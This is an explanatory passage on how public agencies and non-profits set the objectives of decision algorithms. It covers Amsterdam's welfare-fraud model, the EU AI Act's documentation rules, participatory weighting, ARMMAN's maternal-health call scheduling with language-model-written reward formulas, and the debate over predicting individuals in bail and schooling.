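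The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had called for it to end in March 2022. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better test results would not have answered.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though the city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The live results are a good reason not to expand Smart Check, but they don't show that applicants are better off without it. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there were no caseworker selections from the same months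 to compare it with.

### Comparing people over several years

A fair comparison requires running the old and new methods at the same time, so that drift affects both. Random assignment is the most reliable way to do this. A city could draw lots to decide whether the model or a caseworker screens each application, then have investigators handle every selected case identically. One Dutch municipality followed the second of these steps, identical handling, for a model that picked existing welfare claims for re-examination, according to its entry in the Algorithm Register. The municipality later stopped developing an improved version because it could not rule out that the data indirectly revealed people's origins.

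Lotteries are easiest to defend when an agency can't serve everyone at once. Mexico couldn't have started PROGRESA everywhere on the same day, but families in the 186 waiting villages still went without the money for about two years. An agency can't randomly refuse a benefit that people are legally entitled to, but it can randomise how it selects claims for checking.

Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can compare participants with similar people whom the programme did not affect. Amsterdam's Top600 scheme singles out repeat offenders for close attention, partly to reduce reoffending. A study found no sign that the Top600 group reoffended less than a comparison group, a result the city government called disappointing in a letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). This kind of study costs less than an experiment and doesn't require withholding the programme from anyone,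 but people on such a list may differ from the comparison group in ways that aren't recorded. The researchers also noted that the scheme might work for some subgroups, which they had not examined separately.

The agency also has to find out what happens to the people it refuses. HvA's *Amsterdams experiment met de bijstand* describes a trial of three kinds of support for welfare recipients that ran from 2018 to 2021, with four interviews per participant and a final round in 2022. Refused people are harder to keep in a study than recipients, because they have no further contact with the agency and little reason to help it, and those in the worst trouble may be the hardest to find. If researchers reach 60 of 100 refused people and find that 45 are managing financially, the true number could be anywhere from 45 to 85.

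Tax or hospital records would fill many of these gaps at lower cost, but linking them means tracking people who asked for help and didn't get it. Amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports found a partial solution. Lighthouse's journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and shared only the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

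Appeal records are the cheapest of these sources. They are most useful if the agency logs the reason for each refusal, how long the appeal took, and whether it succeeded because of new evidence or because the first decision was wrong. The WISeR records, for instance, include the number of refusals but not how many were mistaken. Since most people never appeal, the agency also needs to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals. That takes staff time, and the agency has an obligation to reverse any wrongful refusals it finds, not just record them.

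### The European duty to document the objective

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to document "what the system is designed to optimise for". High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also requires providers to describe the system's intended purpose, how they labelled the data, why their performance metrics are appropriate, and how accurate the system is for specific groups.

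The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union adopted an amendment in July that postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including those for benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment keeps the list in Annex IV and lets smaller companies supply the same information on a simpler form.

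An honest entry could let a regulator spot a wrong label before anyone is harmed. For example, a provider might write that a tool's purpose is to find patients who need extra care, but that it was designed to predict their total medical costs. A regulator could question that mismatch without testing the tool. The provider must also justify its metrics, which would give the regulator a second chance to notice the problem.

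The documentation would reveal much less about how the system weighs different people's gains. PROGRESA's designers never chose a lower weight for indigenous households, so they could not have documented one. Annex IV requires providers to describe trade-offs, but only those they make in meeting the Act's technical requirements. It doesn't require them to describe how the system weighs one person's interests against another's.

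Some objectives are also set outside the software. A description of how a model works need not include a contract that pays the company for each refusal, or a law that turns a €100 error into a €13,200 debt. Systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as those that add up bank deposits or average a year's income, probably don't count as AI under the Act.

The Act also does not require providers to publish the documentation. Regulators can demand it, and bodies that enforce equality law can request it through regulators, but a refused applicant has no similar right. Amsterdam published more than the Act will require, but the equal treatment it described did not continue once the system was in live use.

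Under the amendment, providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. A provider that corrected a bias and deleted the data could miss a later reversal like the one in Amsterdam. Providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after launch, but the amendment dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

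## Changing the objective, or not optimising at all

Documenting a poor objective doesn't improve it, but changing what the system is trained to predict can help a great deal, as in the American health-care experiment. So can revising the objective as its effects become visible. Someone still has to decide how much each goal should count. Some organisations have asked the people affected to make that decision, and researchers are now testing language models that write the formula from an official's instructions. Some critics think that agencies should stop basing decisions on predictions about individuals altogether.

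### Letting the people affected set the weights

In Pittsburgh, volunteers for the non-profit 412 Food Rescue collect surplus food and deliver it to places such as shelters and food pantries. For WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and co-authors asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build an algorithm that decides where each donation goes. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. A program inferred each person's priorities from their answers, and participants could also write their own scoring rules.

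When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the recipients, and a recipient gets a point for every other recipient ranked below it. The participants also decided how much each group's rankings should count, giving nearly half the weight to the staff and the least to the donors. In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poor areas than the staff had, without making journeys longer.

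This method relies on a few participants to speak for everyone else, and if one of them answers carelessly, the model trained on those answers repeats the mistake with every donation. The test replayed old donations, so it can't show whether anyone ate better.

The United States has consulted people in a similar way about lungs for transplant. From 2005 it ranked patients by a score based on two forecasts for the coming year:

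(expected days alive with a transplant) − 2 × (expected days alive without one)

Multiplying days lived without a transplant by 2 is a choice about whose gains matter most. In an invented example, Olga would live 60 days without a transplant and 250 with one, a gain of 190. Piet would live 140 days without and 340 with, a gain of 200. Piet would gain more, but Olga has priority because she scores 130 (250 − 2 × 60) and he scores 60 (340 − 2 × 140).

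In March 2023 the national transplant network replaced this with a score that combines more goals.

| What the score counts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25% |
| Chance of surviving five years after a transplant | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 20% |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or immune system | 15% |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10% |
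| Having been a living organ donor | 5% |

The network asked patients, doctors and the public to compare the goals in pairs, and researchers simulated the effects of different weights. A committee made the final choice. In the first year, fewer people died waiting and more got a transplant, although more donated lungs were also available.

Despite this preparation, patients with blood type O got fewer transplants than intended under the new weights. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can receive those lungs too. The network raised type O patients' points that September. It could do so quickly because it was tracking results by blood type, which was already in the formula. A group that nobody had thought to measure might have waited much longer for a correction.

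### Planning weeks ahead for mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, around 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more mothers than they can call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began choosing whom to call in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

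SAHELI classes a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It uses details such as her age, education and income to estimate how likely she is to start or stop listening, with and without a call from a health worker. Its objective is to maximise the total number of engaged weeks over a long horizon, with later weeks counting for less. The best plan for thousands of people is too hard to compute exactly, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. A mother's index is the bonus for *not* calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. Health workers then phone the mothers with the highest indices.

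How far ahead a planner looks can change whom it calls. In an invented example, two mothers, Asha and Bina, have stopped listening and won't start again by themselves. A call has a 40% chance of bringing Asha back and a 30% chance of bringing Bina back. But Asha shares her husband's phone, and once she is listening she has a 50% chance each week of stopping for good. Bina has her own phone, and her chance of stopping is only 10%. A planner that looks one week ahead calls Asha, while one that counts every later week equally calls Bina, because calling her brings an average of 3 weeks of listening (0.3 ÷ 0.1), compared with 0.8 for Asha (0.4 ÷ 0.5).

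So a longer horizon doesn't always favour disadvantaged people. It does in Wu and colleagues' welfare model, because people without help keep getting worse off, but here it favours the mother whose circumstances let her keep what she gains. The system's designers choose the horizon and the measure of success without giving Asha a say.

Planning ahead also depends on knowing what a call achieves. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing Act* that ARMMAN's estimates of a call's effect are noisy because the workers make so few calls.

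Even so, the trials are encouraging. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers, calls planned this way cut the loss of listeners by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

A second trial compared two ways of training the forecasting model. One version learned to predict mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible. The other learned to choose the calls that would lead to the most listening, even if its forecasts were less accurate. The researchers assigned 3,000 mothers to each version and 3,000 to a group that got no calls. Workers made 300 calls a week to each of the first two groups for six weeks. The researchers then added up each week's drop in listening from its starting level. Without calls, the total drop was 1,765. Calls chosen by the version trained for accuracy prevented 181 of that drop, and calls chosen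 by the other version prevented 560.

Listening is still a proxy for health. In a later study, researchers interviewed 1,554 mothers about three months after their due dates. Of the mothers the system had selected and workers had called, 31% said they were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24% of similar mothers who got no call. The figures for iron pills were 28% and 23%, a gap that could be due to chance. The interviewers asked about various topics but the chapter reports only three answers, so the calcium result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

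### Turning an instruction into a formula

SAHELI counts a week of listening equally for every mother. But ARMMAN's priorities change, for instance when it moves into a new region, and few health workers can rewrite an optimisation formula. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite it. A manager types a priority, and the model writes several reward functions, short pieces of code that set how much an engaged week counts for each kind of mother. The program simulates the calls each function would produce and shows the model which groups would benefit. The model picks the function that best fits the instruction and starts another round from it.

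They tested this on 16 instructions, using data from 7,668 mothers. For each instruction, a person had also written a formula for comparison. On a scale where random calls score 0 and calls based on the human formula score 1, the language model averaged 0.93. The existing objective, which treats all mothers alike, averaged 0.57.

A high score doesn't mean the formula captures what the manager meant. One instruction was to keep prioritising everyone but "slightly focus on the oldest". The human-written formula gives an engaged week 2.1 points for a mother in the oldest group and 0.1 for anyone else, 21 times as much. One of the language model's formulas gives 1.2 points and 1 point, which seems much closer to "slightly". The model averaged 0.99 on this instruction, so the test hardly distinguishes between the two formulas. This is probably because calls are limited, and any bonus big enough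 to move older mothers up the list has much the same effect.

The vaguest instruction asked the model to infer which mothers might have technical trouble reaching the phone. The human formula favoured women whose phone belonged to their husband or family. Only about 6% of the characteristics the language model used matched those in the human formula. One of its formulas required the husband to own the phone and the mother to be registered with one of a few organisations, which leaves out women who use another relative's phone. The average score was still 0.92, perhaps because the model had found characteristics that tend to occur with the right ones. If so, its formulas would not help a woman who has trouble reaching the phone but lacks the substitute characteristic.

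### Who gets a call when the instruction is vague

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the original objective and have the language model add small bonuses to it. In effect they maximise

λ × (total engagement) − (1 − λ) × (distance from the preferred mix of people)

The language model sets λ implicitly through the size of the bonuses, which it adjusts after each simulated round. The simulation has 800 mothers, half of them on low incomes, and allows 400 calls a round.

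| Objective | Calls to low-income mothers | Calls to high-income mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Total engagement only | 88 | 312 |
| The target written into the prompt | 200 | 200 |
| What happened when the prompt favoured low-income mothers | 300 | 100 |

The original objective strongly favoured richer mothers. The instruction more than reversed this, though the paper describes it as a slight preference. A flaw in the feedback may be part of the reason. In a published log from a run that favoured older mothers, their share of calls had passed the 50% target. The program reported success but still advised the model to raise their bonus "to reach 50% coverage", and their share rose again. Total engagement fell under every preference Xiong and Tambe tried.

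In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) show how one vague word can determine who gets priority. They trained two versions of a small language model to write these formulas, one with a standard method and one with a more cautious method, then asked each to favour mothers who preferred midday calls and had registered through an NGO. The table shows how much a week of listening counts among NGO-registered mothers.

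| Preferred time for calls | Standard version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 to 12:30 | 4 | 1 |
| 12:30 to 3:00 | 3 | 4 |
| Any other time | 1 | 1 |

A mother who prefers 11 o'clock is at the top of the first list but gets no priority on the second. When the instruction was to favour the young and the elderly, both versions also gave extra points for low education, which nobody had asked for.

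The cautious method allows for doubt about which formula people would prefer. If a judge prefers one formula with probability q, training assumes the worst case between

q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ at 0.1, a 60% preference could be anything from 45% to 75%, so the model learns little from it. A 90% preference stays above 80%. In simulations without added noise, the most cautious version scored 6% higher against human-written formulas than the standard one. But the judge in training was another language model, so caution about its answers can't correct a view that it holds consistently and that ARMMAN doesn't share.

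None of these experiments compared who got calls when the same request was worded clearly and when it was worded vaguely. They were also simulations, and most used models far weaker than today's. A stronger model should make fewer outright mistakes, but the word "slightly" still doesn't specify how many calls a manager is willing to divert from other mothers. The model could prompt the manager for that number, or show two call lists to choose from.

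*Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit of how language models judge allocations, recommends showing users which idea of fairness a model applies, because rewording the prompt can change it. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) notes that turning nuanced expert advice into numbers can take a lot of work and expertise.

Officials could let a program infer the weights from experts' feedback instead of describing their goals in words. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues tried this with ARMMAN's data in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024). One set of learned weights raised calls to less educated mothers by 25% but their listening by only 0.4%. Judging that change by the number of calls would greatly overestimate its effect.

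### People the instruction never mentioned

Any bonus for one group takes calls from others. In a test by Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, an instruction to prioritise low-income mothers reduced the benefit to highly educated ones, although it didn't mention education. When an instruction named two groups, the language model sometimes chose a formula that helped one a lot and harmed the other, even when a better formula for both was available.

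Their remedy is to let the language model propose formulas but not choose between them. A separate program scores each formula on every goal, and the user picks the rule for combining the scores, such as adding them up or using only the lowest (maximin). If each score is between 0.9 and 1 ÷ 0.9 times its true value (roughly within 10%), the chosen formula is at most 19% worse than the best one available (1 − 0.9²).

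The user can also add the goal of leaving other groups' benefits unchanged. The next table compares this with asking the language model to avoid side effects. A larger shift means more of the benefit moved between groups the instruction did not mention.

| Method | Gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
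| Separate program, favoured groups only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Separate program, with side effects as a further goal | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to be careful eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effects. Measuring the side effects and factoring them into the choice reduced them by two-thirds. The experiment used real data on the mothers but made-up figures for how they respond to calls, so the exact numbers may differ in practice. The program also protects only groups that someone has recorded. Adding another goal can also do harm. For example, fairness rules applied to a single round of lending can lead to loans that borrowers can't repay.

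### The case against predicting individuals

All these remedies assume that optimising is worthwhile once the objective is right. Wang and colleagues doubt this for "predictive optimisation", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems and found at least partial evidence of the same seven faults in each.

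Several of those faults are already familiar, such as poor labels, data that don't match the people judged, and forecasts that don't show which action would help. Others concern the accuracy and savings that the method is supposed to offer. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can predict people's lives very accurately, with or without machine learning. They also argue that a proper right to challenge decisions needs staff, whose cost uses up the savings that made automation attractive. In their view, a designer can't remove these faults without giving up the method's advantages, so developers should have to prove that such a system is justified before using it.

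Their example is a fictional American state that replaces its minimum driving age with two requirements. Applicants must pass a driving test, and their accident risk, as predicted by a model, must be low enough. At first accidents fall. Then families start moving to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and rejected teenagers can't find out why they were turned down. Parents can't plan when to buy a car, because nobody knows when a child will be allowed to drive. A fixed age of 16 is a crude rule, but everyone can understand it and plan around it.

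Rules also have faults. Johnson and Zhang, who defend prediction, argue that officials rarely test whether their rules work, and that interest groups can get favoured categories written into them. Wang and colleagues, who report this argument, reply that officials could test rules too, and that simple formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

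Some of the worst harm to poor people came from systems that don't predict anyone's future. Robodebt averaged incomes, and South Africa's bank checks add up deposits. Giving up individual prediction would not have prevented the harm from either.

### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan, who co-wrote that critique, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that it makes little sense to call an algorithm fair or unfair by itself, because fairness depends on the whole organisation that uses it. Even if COMPAS made equally many errors about Black and White defendants, you could still ask whether a state should jail people for crimes they haven't committed.

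When Kentucky's courts introduced risk scores, for example, White defendants benefited more than Black ones. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the scores could not have revealed.

Narayanan also explains why objectives are hard to write. In a 1959 paper, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't say in the abstract how much they value one goal against another, and find out only by choosing between particular policies. A manager at ARMMAN may not know what "slightly" means until she sees which mothers would lose their calls. On this view, people should set goals while they build and test a system, when they can see its results.

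Narayanan still wants public bodies to state their goals in a form the public can check, and complains that organ allocation shifted towards maximising total benefit with little public debate. The US lung score is a partial exception, because its designers consulted the public and gave only a quarter of the weight to survival after a transplant. Narayanan also doubts that scholars can settle how much inequality a system should correct, and thinks voters have to be persuaded.

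### The case for an explicit objective

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied bias in people and algorithms. In a 2004 experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs. Those with White-sounding names got about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names. Proving this took thousands of applications, and the experiment provided no way to make employers stop. Mullainathan also helped uncover the bias in the American health-care algorithm. Changing the label it was trained to predict removed most of that bias in tests.

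Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and co-authors argue from such cases that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find and correct. An investigator can read the objective, examine the training data and run the program again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human judge. Human discretion is not a neutral alternative, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers. But the argument depends on investigators having access to the model and its data. The health-care researchers had a hospital's records, but a company that keeps its model secret may be as hard to investigate as any employer.

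Their best-known evidence is a 2018 study of bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk.

The researchers faced the problem of selective labels: nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get around this, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and count as jailed the 10 with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge, so the researchers can compare how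 many in each group fail to appear.

They estimate, in figures that Narayanan quotes, that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" means failing to appear in court. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail. Judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, which suggests that they misjudged risk and were not just being lenient or strict. These results come from simulations, and as Kentucky shows, real judges may use a score in ways that change its effect.

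### What the bail study leaves out

A judge may care about more than whether the defendant returns to court. She may release a risky defendant because he is 18 or because his children depend on him, and that would look like an error if judged only by a model's predictions of missed court dates. Kleinberg and co-authors call this omitted payoff bias. They checked some other aims, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, and the model still did better than the judges. They could not check aims that weren't recorded in the data.

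Narayanan reports research showing that judges who overrule risk scores often do so for moral reasons, such as a defendant's youth. In another study, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they had information it lacked. That is a good reason to let those judges depart from the score, but most judges did no better by overruling it.

The larger omission is the harm of jail itself. Comparing the judges and the model at the same jailing rate doesn't show how many people should be in jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. If they are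 right, the system jails far too many people, even though the model is better than the judges at choosing whom to jail.

### Do schools need a score for every pupil?

For about a decade, Wisconsin has used a model to warn schools which pupils are at risk of not graduating. In 2023 Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe published the first large study of its long-term effects. The model ranked pupils' risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

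They also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Pupils who drop out are concentrated in certain schools and districts, and they argue that choosing whole schools for extra help would target it just as efficiently as scoring individuals. For example, if 20 of 100 pupils at one school will drop out and only 2 of 100 at another, helping everyone at the first school reaches 20 of the 22 without any predictions about individuals.

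This works for help that suits a whole school, such as smaller classes or more counsellors. If the district can afford intensive tutoring for only 30 pupils, choosing them at random within the first school would reach about 6 future drop-outs, while choosing them by a good individual score could reach many more. Whether this works also depends on how the people at risk are spread out. In the eviction research mentioned earlier, targeting individuals worked much better than targeting neighbourhoods.

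The Wisconsin study shows that an accurate score can add little when pupils' surroundings explain most of the risk. It also shows that ranking pupils correctly doesn't by itself keep them in school, but it doesn't show that individual prediction is useless.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts. A school district could give some schools scores for individual students, spend the same amount on general support in others, and compare graduation rates. A court could record why judges overrule a score and what happens afterwards. An agency could add up what it spends on appeals and check whether automation still saves money. The answers will probably differ from one service to another, which would make it hard to justify a general verdict for or against prediction.

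Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. No experiment can show how many missed court dates would justify a month in jail, or whether 212 of 400 calls is too many to move from richer mothers to poorer ones. People who think the state should never jail someone for a predicted crime will still object even if the predictions improve. Surveys like Stevenson and Mayson's can reveal what people would choose, but someone still has to decide whether to use the average answer as the weight, and the people most likely to be jailed may answer differently from everyone else.

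Kleinberg and co-authors compare an algorithm with the flawed decisions people make now, and favour it if it does better. Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who must show that the algorithm is legitimate before anyone uses it. When the evidence is thin, as it was when Amsterdam ended its pilot, the two approaches lead to opposite decisions. The choice between them depends partly on how often new systems turn out worse than the people they replace, which researchers could count. It also depends on a value judgement about whether it is worse for the state to introduce a new injustice or to leave an existing one in place.
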